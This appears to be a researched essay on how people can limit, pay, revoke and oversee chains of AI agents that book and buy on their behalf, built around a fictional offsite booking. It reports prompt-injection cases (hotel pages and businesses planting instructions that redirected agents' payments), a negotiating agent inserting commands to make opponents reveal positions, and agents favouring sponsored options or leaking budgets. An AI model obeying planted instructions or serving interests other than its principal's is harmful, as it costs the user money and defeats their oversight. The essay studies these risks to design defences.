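Economists usually address hidden action by paying for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. The miner finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage he doesn't work hard, and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make him work hard, and the employer then expects $1,433 after paying the bonus.

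Some software responds to such a bonus in this way. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained a program to set payments for other programs when it could see only outcomes. In their basic method, the paid program works out its best response to the current payments, the paying program adjusts the payments to that response, and they repeat this until nothing changes. In one test, two agents collected red and blue coins, and each valued its own colour five times as much as the other's. The learned payments led them to leave each other's coins alone, and worked better than a simpler hand-written scheme that cost the same.

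But Ivanov and colleagues added the payments directly to the number that the agents learn to maximise, so the agents were bound to respond to them. A language model isn't maximising any such number while it books a hotel. If B promises C €100 for finding a better hotel, C reads the promise as text, which may affect what it does, but not necessarily in proportion to the money. Threats are no more reliable, since AI agents have, as Cheong and colleagues put it, "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake".

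C's owner has all three, and most of the economics applies to the owner. A company that earns more from one hotel can instruct C to favour it, train C to bring in revenue, or keep whichever version of C earns the most. The mark-up calculation then applies even if C has no concept of money. According to Phelps, most of the rewards and penalties on blockchain platforms for AI agents already go to the operator or designer. Some platforms make the operator deposit a bond, which it loses if an audit uncovers misconduct. A bond makes the penalty $P$ credible, and a wealthy owner could also afford the advance payment in the table. The model in Ivanov et al. rules out such an advance because it only allows payments to the agent.

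Economics has less to offer when nobody is paying for an agent's bias, as when Claude Code prefers Claude's answers. A better contract with its owner wouldn't change that preference, but different training or instructions might. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models against an opponent that tries to extract their principal's secrets or mislead them, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests similar skills. Both papers concern the other party in a negotiation. Such training is less reassuring when the worry is the agent's own maker, since the maker usually decides what the agent learns.

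Software is easier to test than a human broker. B can send C the same request a hundred times with small changes, whereas a human would soon become suspicious. Researchers found the preference for sponsored flights this way. Such tests go out of date, however. Maier and his co-authors found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, against roughly 71% in the original study, and suspect that OpenAI had changed the model offered under that name.

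Tests and bonds make disloyalty less likely, but C may still prefer the car park. For agents that Ana can't pay, watch or retrain, limiting how much they can spend in her name matters more, because a €500 limit works even on an agent that doesn't care about money.

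## Limiting and withdrawing the authority given to agents

A €500 limit works even on an agent that doesn't care about money, because Ana's bank enforces it. But if B has such a limit and hires C, which hires D, something has to prevent the three of them from spending €500 each. And if Ana changes her mind, cancelling B's authority has to cancel D's too, preferably before D signs anything. Her power to stop or redirect the work, the fourth condition, depends on both the limit and the cancellation applying to the whole chain.

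### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If agent A may book hotels and flights until 1 March, it can let agent B book hotels until 15 February, but it can't let B hire cars or keep booking until April. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the authority the sub-task requires, so that an attacker who takes over an agent at the end of the chain can't do much damage. They would also restrict which permissions an agent may grant, since an agent that books hotels well may be a poor judge of other agents.

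A could tell B about its limits, but B might ignore them or forget to tell C. Putting the limits into a credential, a piece of data that an agent presents to prove what it may do, is safer. Most credentials on the web give full access to anyone who has them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can restrict further, while nobody can remove a restriction that an earlier holder added.

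The method uses a function $H$ that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. With Ana's bank as the issuer, it would go like this:

1. The bank picks a random identifier $n$ and calculates $s_0 = H(K, n)$ with its secret key $K$. It gives $n$ and $s_0$ to A.
2. A writes a restriction $c_1$, "hotels only, at most €12,000". It calculates $s_1 = H(s_0, c_1)$, using the previous code as the key, and gives B $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$.
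3. B adds $c_2$, "only in Lisbon", calculates $s_2 = H(s_1, c_2)$ and gives C the identifier, both restrictions and $s_2$. C does the same for D.
4. When D tries to pay, the bank recalculates the whole chain from $K$. If the last code matches, it checks the payment against every restriction.

C can't remove "only in Lisbon" because it would need $s_1$, which it can't calculate from $s_2$. Adding "anywhere in Portugal" wouldn't help either, because a payment has to satisfy all the restrictions. If B secretly gives C its own code, C gains B's authority but no more. Agents can pass on a credential without contacting the bank first.

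A restriction can also require proof from someone else. Agent A could require a fresh confirmation from Ana's phone for any payment above €1,000, and no later agent could remove that requirement.

Total spending is harder to limit. The bank checks each payment separately, so a credential for "payments up to €8,000" allows two payments of €8,000. C could also give the same credential to two sub-agents. The bank can prevent overspending by keeping a running total for the identifier $n$, which is in every copy of the credential. If A has divided the money between a hotel and flights, the bank needs a separate total for each.

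### Dividing €30,000

Ye and Tan designed a type of contract for keeping such totals. They mention an engineering team whose agents reportedly ran up a $47,000 bill in 2025, because two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and nobody had set a budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define a contract as a list of seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

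B's contract might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | In B's contract |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | What the agent receives | 40 guests, Lisbon, dates in May, access needs |
| $O$ | What it must deliver | A confirmed booking and an invoice |
| $S$ | Tools and skills it may use | Hotel search, email, hiring one broker |
| $R$ | What it may consume | €12,000 and 200,000 tokens of text |
| $T$ | Start and duration | 14 days from 2 February |
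| $\Phi$ | Conditions for success | Price, location, rating, meeting room, step-free access |
| $\Psi$ | Events that end the contract | A budget or the time runs out, or Ana cancels |

Together, the budgets of sub-agents may not exceed their parent's. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for surprises and dividing the rest in proportion to the expected work. If A keeps 10% of Ana's €30,000, it has €27,000 to hand out. With weights of 4, 4 and 1, the hotel and the flights get €12,000 each and the programme gets €3,000. If the flights cost only €10,500, the remaining €1,500 returns to A's reserve, raising it to €4,500. B can pass its €12,000 on to C. If C then gives D €8,000 for the deposit, C has €4,000 left for any other sub-agent.

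The contract counts as fulfilled when the conditions that B has met carry enough weight. If the five conditions have equal weight and B needs 80% of the total, a hotel without step-free access passes as long as it meets the other four conditions. To prevent this, access must carry more than 20% of the weight.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contracts also cut the permitted number of attempts from six to three, so the budget alone doesn't explain the saving. In another test, three agents researched 50 topics, and their budgets never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software can count the tokens used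 in a call to a model only after the call ends.

Money is easier to control, since a payment order states the amount and the bank can refuse it. But an agent can also commit to paying later. If D pays €8,000 towards a €12,000 booking, the other €4,000 may not be due until May. A budget that counts only payments would let C spend that €4,000 on something else in February. The budget should therefore subtract the full €12,000 when D signs.

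### Buying while Ana is away

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. This is a drawback for shopping, because the hotel couldn't tell whether Ana's bank would honour D's credential. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures that a seller can also check. Google developed AP2 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in securely. Version 0.2, which came out on 28 April 2026 according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, added support for purchases made while the person is absent.

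AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which means it sets limits, or closed, which means it approves one particular purchase. If Ana is present, she sees the exact purchase and signs the closed mandates herself. If she is away, the procedure is longer:

1. A drafts open mandates, say for a hotel in Lisbon for 40 people in May and for a payment of up to €12,000.
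2. Ana approves them on a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The mandates include A's public key, so that only A can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. A chooses a hotel, and the hotel signs a description of the exact purchase.
4. A signs the closed mandates for that purchase and attaches the open ones.
5. The hotel's software compares the purchase with Ana's checkout limits, and the provider of the payment credential compares the amount with her payment limits. Both sides return signed receipts.

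AP2 treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, so fixed code does all the checking. A shares only the limits each party needs for its check. The hotel therefore need not learn that Ana would have paid €12,000, though an agent could still reveal this during the negotiation.

A limit requiring step-free access would be harder to include than a limit on price. AP2 allows new types of limit, but someone has to define the data format and exactly how the limit is checked. If hotels' checkout data doesn't state whether there are steps at the door, the software can't check the limit.

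AP2 also forbids an agent from attempting a second purchase under its mandates unless it has received a rejection for the first. The agent that must follow this rule may be the attacker, so the payment provider would be wise to count purchases too. In 2026 EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework that would help with this. It proposes a shared record of what a customer has authorised, which the companies involved could consult for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets.

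The AP2 specification explicitly leaves out how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another. Under the current version, C and D could search for hotels while A, which has the key, signs for the purchase. This would at least bring the decision to pay closer to Ana.

Other standards cover different parts of the chain. Tomašev and colleagues reviewed four of them shortly before AP2's new version came out, and most of the gaps in this table come from their review:

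| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connecting agents to tools | Partial access to a tool, long delegation chains |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Finding other agents, handing over tasks, status reports | Proof that the work is done, agreement on scope and cost beforehand |
| AP2 | Signed limits on purchases and payments | Passing on mandates, holding money until a check succeeds, settling disputes |
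| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Product search, checkout and delivery | Tasks that aren't purchases |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest closing the gap in partial access with credentials based on macaroons. Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, take a similar approach, though anyone can submit a draft and few become standards. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes short-lived credentials that become narrower with each hand-over and record the number of hand-overs. They also contain a digest of the person's original instruction. D could use the digest to check that a copy of Ana's message is genuine, but somebody would still have to send D the copy.

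Companies are now trying to keep these standards compatible. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes one such effort among payment companies. But new standards keep appearing. Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the companies working on an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026).

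### Knowing which agent it is

The bank can't apply D's limits if it can't tell D from another agent. Anyone who gets hold of a macaroon can use it unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular device or key. AP2 always ties an open mandate to the agent's key. This proves that the right key signed the purchase, but the broker could have replaced the model behind C and kept the key.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity for AI agents with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it behaves, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. If the behaviour stops matching the fingerprint, someone may have swapped the model. This test could be hard to apply because providers update their models often, and a test strict enough to catch a swap might also reject a legitimate update.

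Identifying an agent doesn't establish what it is allowed to do. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) argues that an agent's authority must also be explicit, limited, auditable and revocable. According to *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026), the American standards agency NIST is still working out the basic requirements, such as how to distinguish agents from people and how to establish that someone has delegated a task.

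### Reaching every agent in the chain

Ana can withdraw authority by letting it expire or by cancelling it. Cancelling is simple when all the agents depend on one service. If the bank stops accepting the identifier $n$, every credential derived from it fails at the next attempt to pay, including those of agents Ana has never heard of. To cancel only the credentials of C and its sub-agents, the bank needs a label that marks C's branch.

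Withdrawing authority is harder when the agents use several services. C may have opened an account with a booking site that never checks with Ana's bank. The cancellation then has to travel down the chain, and each agent or service has to act on it. If each one checks for cancellations every ten minutes, a cancellation can take half an hour to get from A through B and C to D, and D can sign many agreements in that time. AAP, a July 2026 IETF draft, proposes that cancellations reach all participating organisations within a fixed time.

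Expiry doesn't depend on a message arriving. If D's credential lasts five minutes and only A can renew it, Ana can end D's authority within five minutes by stopping A's renewals, even if C doesn't cooperate. A 14-day job requires 4,032 renewals per agent, which software can easily handle. But an outage at A's provider would also stop the work, perhaps after the outbound flights are booked but before the return flights are.

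Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel credentials throughout the chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This would be faster than waiting for Ana to notice, but a false alarm could also interrupt a booking.

None of these methods works if the agent has Ana's password. She would have to change it, and she could do little about anything the agent had already copied. Biometric Update reports that NIST has noticed people sharing too many of their credentials with agents.

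### Agreements outlast the agents that made them

Suppose D pays the deposit at 9:40 and Ana cancels B's authority at 10:00. The cancellation reaches C and D within seconds, and neither can spend any more money. The hotel still has the €8,000 and an agreement that was valid when D signed it. It isn't one of Ana's agents, and it never received its rights from B.

In the Agent Contracts model, cancelling releases whatever the agent hasn't used, so €4,000 of B's €12,000 returns to A. The model has no way to recover what B has already used. This matters little when the resource is computing time, because cancelling at least stops further waste. Agreements may also leave further obligations. The hotel may still expect the other €4,000 in May, even if no agent is authorised to pay it. Who bears such losses is a legal question.

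Ana's power to stop the work therefore shrinks as it proceeds. Before D signs, stopping costs her nothing. After the deposit, it costs her €8,000. Once another agent has bought €12,000 of non-refundable flights, it costs her €20,000, two-thirds of her budget, even though every agent will still obey the stop button.

Withdrawing all authority at once can even make things worse, because no agent can then cancel Ana's remaining bookings or ask for refunds. It seems better to have separate permissions for making commitments and for getting out of them, and to withdraw only the first in an emergency.

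Cancelling an agent doesn't cancel the agreements it has made, so some of the protection has to be written into those agreements or put in place before them. A cooling-off period lets the buyer withdraw for a set time after signing. For a hotel booking, this usually means paying more for a refundable rate. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, booking an unchecked hotel meant an expected loss of about €1,100. A refundable rate is worth up to that much extra if someone is certain to discover any access problem in time to cancel. If the chance of that is only one in two, the rate is worth about €560 extra.

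In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until certain conditions are met. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the agent that does the work also puts down a bond. The work counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and puts down a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides cases that software can't settle. If the period ends two weeks after a booking in February, Ana can no longer object when her colleague reaches the steps in May, and the discovery will only hurt the agent's reputation. If it runs until May, the broker's money is tied up for three months, and the broker will probably charge for that. The hotel might also refuse, since it wants to hold the deposit itself in case the group doesn't come.

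Confirmation before an irreversible action is the only one of these measures that prevents the commitment altogether. Tomašev and colleagues would make it compulsory, and AP2 provides it when the person is present. The hotel loses nothing and Ana spends only a minute or two, though the room may be gone by the time she answers, and people who get too many such requests stop reading them. A summary with the hotel's name, the dates and the price would give her no reason to wonder whether there are steps. It would help more if the screen also listed what nobody had checked.

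These measures work best together. D could reserve a room that it can cancel free of charge, C could get written confirmation of the access route, and Ana could read that confirmation before approving the deposit. When a hotel offers only a non-refundable rate and wants an answer within the hour, her approval is the only safeguard left.

### Permitted and still wrong

D could have paid for the hotel with the steps even if every limit in this section had been in force. The payment was below €12,000 and went to a hotel in Lisbon for dates in May. D had a valid credential, and nobody had cancelled it. The hotel by the car park, which C preferred for its commission, would also have met the limits. Permissions restrict what an agent can access and how much it can lose, but they can't ensure that it uses them for Ana's purpose unless someone has turned that purpose into conditions that software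 can check.

Outsiders can take advantage of this gap. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing authority it legitimately holds. A hotel's web page could contain an instruction for AI agents to select the non-refundable rate. If D followed it, the bank would see an ordinary payment within the limits. Strict limits would make the trick less profitable but wouldn't reveal it.

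American Express has had the same difficulty deciding which mistakes to cover. In October 2026 it published a framework for recording what a customer has asked an agent to buy, and it plans to protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail when the request is subjective, with "best" and "really nice" as the company's examples. A claim based on a request for "somewhere people will like" would probably fail too.

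## What happens when agents bargain on a person's behalf

A spending limit caps what Ana can lose, but she can't tell from it whether she got a good price. Suppose she would pay up to €20,000 for the right hotel and gives A that figure as its limit. The hotel would accept as little as €12,000. Both sides prefer any price in between to no deal, so they are bargaining over a surplus of €8,000.

An agent that wins 60% of the surplus for Ana pays €15,200, while one that wins 35% pays €17,200. Either can truthfully report that it booked the right hotel within budget. Ana can't see the €2,000 difference without knowing the lowest price the hotel would accept, which the hotel has good reason to keep secret.

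She could compare the two agents over many bookings. But if prices also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of €3,000, she would need about 35 bookings with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With one offsite a year, she will never make that many. A hotel chain that negotiates every day could compare its own agents within weeks.

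### Better models get better prices

Researchers can have different agents negotiate over the same goods. The newest such experiment with real people is Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each gave away a book. Each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and then a Claude agent traded for them. The employees and their agents also ranked ten books, and they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly. When it reran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

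An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), measured that difference in dollars. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, but the participants didn't know this. One of the all-Opus markets was real and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

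In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the difference was 12% or 13%. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. On a €16,000 hotel bill, 12% would be about €1,900, though the percentage may well not be the same for hotels as for second-hand goods.

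The participants barely noticed the difference between the models' deals. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but that could be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This sample is too small to show whether there was a real preference, and some people may have cared more about getting the right item than about two dollars. Still, the participants could compare results from all four markets side by side, while Ana would see only one.

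All the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues. A tougher market might widen the gap between models. The agents also made mistakes unrelated to price, such as when one bought its owner a snowboard he already had.

### Taking the first offer

To study larger markets, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an agent for each. The customers wanted particular dishes from a restaurant or services from a contractor, along with features such as parking. The experiment scored each purchase as

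$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the customer's request is worth, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. By this measure, a cheap hotel with steps at the door would be a pure loss for Ana. The customers were simulated too, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a bad deal.

Stronger models generally did better, but not in every respect. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

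Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. This costs a customer little when the offers are similar, but it becomes expensive when a better one is on its way. Suppose each hotel's quote for Ana's group is equally likely to be anything from €12,000 to €20,000. The first quote then averages €16,000, while the lowest of three averages €14,000. Bansal and colleagues warn that if many agents take the first offer, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

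A possible remedy comes from Smith's 1980 protocol, in which every task announcement carried a deadline for bids. Ana's payment software could refuse to accept any offer before the deadline or before three have arrived. This would work as long as no hotel insisted on an answer within the hour.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat, using invented awards, fake reviews, rumours about competitors and hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the business that had planted them.

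### A generous limit can raise the price

Ana can lose money just by telling her agent her true limit of €20,000. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. For each product, the buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Its instructions were to get the lowest price it could and to reveal its budget only if necessary.

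Buyers' agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept any offer they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because an agent with less than the retail price can't buy within budget without a discount. But some weaker models with large budgets paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it.

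*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes such behaviour to the way developers train general-purpose assistants. Habits that make an assistant pleasant to use can lead it to disclose too much too early, give way too easily and prefer a bad agreement to none. Honesty is part of the difficulty because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a candid answer about how flexible the buyer is on price can help the seller make an offer but weaken the buyer's position.

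Low budgets cause other problems. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with just under 3% for the much stronger o3. The law would determine whether Ana had to honour such a deal. Some agents with low budgets also kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated its final price.

Zhu and colleagues then compared uneven pairs on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed:

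| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount | Compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | Buyer pays 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | Buyer pays 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | Seller takes in 6.9% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | Seller takes in 14.1% less |

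A weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The percentages in the last column come from average payments of well over a million dollars, so they mostly reflect houses. Some of the models are also very old now. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether those who got worse deals would have noticed.

In Ana's case, the bank could enforce the €20,000 limit without telling A what it is, so that A can't reveal it. A would see only a target of, say, €15,000 and would have to ask before going higher.

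### What instructions can change

In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain hard did little to make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for those prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers got, and buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

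More elaborate instructions can make a large difference. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results compare instructions and can't show what a stronger model would have gained. The competition also didn't test whether people notice when their agent gets them a poor deal.

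Friendly agents reached agreement more often than dominant ones but got less out of each deal. Which is better depends on how much the person loses when a negotiation fails. Suppose a dominant agent wins 60% of Ana's €8,000 surplus but closes only 60% of its negotiations, while a friendly one wins 45% and closes 90%. The dominant agent would save her €2,880 on average and the friendly one €3,240. If Ana could easily get the same terms from another hotel, she would lose little from a failed negotiation, and the dominant agent would be the better choice.

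The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their positions. Opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of all agents. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Before each negotiation, the best all-round agent worked out its priorities, acceptable prices, walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It had safeguards to keep all this hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that its opponents rated it among the most satisfying to deal with.

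Both sets of results can be true if telling a model to "bargain hard" adds little to what it already does, while giving it a detailed method of preparing adds a lot. That favours whoever can pay experts to write and test the instructions, which a hotel chain is more likely to do than Ana.

### Giving an agent a goal that isn't one's own

Ana might do better still by misleading her own agent. If she tells A that she can't pay more than €14,000, it will hold out for a lower price than it would with the true figure. Economists call this strategic delegation. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that people can gain an advantage by delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives. The best delegate is typically less eager for an agreement than the principal.

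Fershtman and Judd applied the idea to competing firms in 1987. Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price minus the cost per unit is 30 minus their combined output:

$$p - c = 30 - q_1 - q_2$$

1. If each manager maximises profit, the best output is half of what remains after subtracting the rival's output from 30. Both firms produce 10. The margin is 10, and each makes a profit of 100.
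2. Now one owner tells her manager to give weight to sales as well as profit. In effect, the manager counts each unit as worth 6 more than it really earns. He produces 14, and the rival cuts its output to 8. The margin is 8, so the first firm makes 112 and the second 64.
3. The second owner gives the same instruction. Both firms produce 12, the margin falls to 6, and each makes 72.

| First owner's instruction | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager also weights sales |
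|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 100 (rival 100) | 64 (rival 112) |
| Weight sales as well | 112 (rival 64) | 72 (rival 72) |

Each owner makes more by asking for sales, whatever the rival does, even though neither wants sales for their own sake. Both therefore ask for sales, and each earns 72 instead of 100. Customers benefit because they get 24 units instead of 20, at a price that is 4 lower. Ana is one of those customers when hotels compete for her booking in this way.

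When Ana bargains with a single hotel, nobody benefits if the negotiation fails. Suppose their agents split the difference between the limits they are given. With the true limits, €20,000 for Ana and €12,000 for the hotel, they agree on €16,000. If Ana tells A that her limit is €14,000, they agree on €13,000 and she saves €3,000. But if the hotel has also told its agent to accept no less than €18,000, the agents find no overlap and the whole €8,000 surplus is lost.

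People who bargain for themselves also hide their limits. In a textbook model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit. Both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, and the two trade at the price halfway between the limits they state. In the best-known solution, the buyer understates their limit and the seller overstates theirs, so they miss 44% of the deals that would benefit them both. The missed deals are the least valuable, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

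AI agents could make strategic delegation much more common. Human negotiators with exactly the right degree of stubbornness are hard to find, but a principal can, at least in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

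An owner can change a rival's behaviour in this way only if the rival believes that the instruction is real and won't change. Software agents could make this easier to establish, because they may be able to read each other's code. But if the hotel knows that A can ask Ana for more money, it has a reason to hold out until A does. Ana's power to redirect the work, which makes her a principal, can therefore weaken her bargaining position.

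Strategic delegation also makes fidelity harder to judge. If Ana's recorded limit is €14,000 and A walks away from a hotel at €14,500, A has followed her instructions and lost her a deal she wanted. Anyone who later compares A's conduct with the mandate will find nothing wrong. She could avoid this by telling A that €14,000 is an opening position, but then A knows she'd pay more, and the hotel's agent may get A to reveal this.

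### What cheaper search is worth

The €2,000 in the hotel example is the difference between two agents' results, and Ana might not have done better than the weaker agent herself. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), statistical programs built for the task captured the most surplus, while agents based on GPT-4o could do as well as people. Agents can also pursue deals that nobody would otherwise have time for. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart has used automated negotiators since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that people couldn't feasibly handle one by one.

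Search may be worth as much to Ana as skilled bargaining. Suppose again that each hotel's quote is equally likely to be anything from €12,000 to €20,000. After $n$ quotes, the lowest one averages

$$12{,}000 + \frac{8{,}000}{n+1}$$

If each quote costs Ana €100 of her time, she should get eight. She can then expect to pay about €12,890, or €13,690 including her time. If an agent can get a quote for €1, it should ask 88 hotels, and the total falls to about €12,180. This saves her roughly €1,500, as long as the agent waits for the quotes and compares them.

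The saving could shrink if everyone searched this way. Hotels that answer 88 enquiries for each booking might start ignoring them or charging for quotes, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether such congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search. Easier search can intensify competition, but experiments have found that independent pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. If hotels' agents did that, all 88 quotes would be too high.

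Searching widely is also less useful when the agent doesn't know what the person likes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches on people's behalf. The clones can consider any number of candidates but represent their owners imperfectly. If a good match depends on enough different characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. That suggests an agent can be very helpful in finding a cheap hotel for 40 people in May, but less helpful in finding somewhere people will like.

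A could therefore do the searching and haggling and leave the final choice to Ana. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares this arrangement with two others, one in which the person proposes and the AI criticises, and one in which the AI decides while the person watches. It also cites earlier research suggesting that people may prefer a worse agent if it demands less thought. Ana could easily compare three hotel offers, along with the prices that A had turned down, but she'd find it harder to do the same for flights, buses, meals and insurance in the same week.

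## How many agents one person can oversee

Ana can compare three hotel offers in a few minutes, but the offsite also needs flights, buses, meals and insurance, and she has a company to run. Whether she meets the third condition, knowledge, depends on how much of her attention each agent needs.

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Ana's is one, because only A reports to her. A could start 20 more agents without changing that number, so it is a poor measure of how much she knows about their work. If she checks each agent's work herself, her time limits how many she can oversee. She can have other agents check for her, but then she needs a good reason to trust them.

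### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers worked out a limit for the first case when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time $NT$, which is how long the operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator must then spend an interaction time $IT$ on it. The robot takes up a fraction $IT/(IT+NT)$ of the operator's time, and the number of robots that one person can handle, the fan-out, is the inverse of that fraction:

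$$FO = \frac{IT+NT}{IT} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

If an agent works alone for 40 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the person overseeing it can help eight other agents during those 40 minutes, so the fan-out is nine.

Ana's agents won't all be alike. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a test for mixed teams. While any one agent $i$ runs alone, the person must have time to attend to all the others:

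$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j$$

Suppose the flight agent can run for 60 minutes before it needs 10 minutes of Ana's attention, the catering agent can run for 30 before it needs 5, and the hotel agent can run for 12 before it needs 5. Ana would be busy less than 60% of the time, but the team still fails the test. If the flight and catering agents need her one after the other, they take 15 minutes, and the hotel agent can run for only 12 without her.

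A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting more work done. They also imagine a robot that could run alone for a long time if its operator wrote the instructions in formal logic, but writing them might take more time than the robot saved. Ana would have the same problem if A needed a ten-page brief.

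### Nine in theory, three in practice

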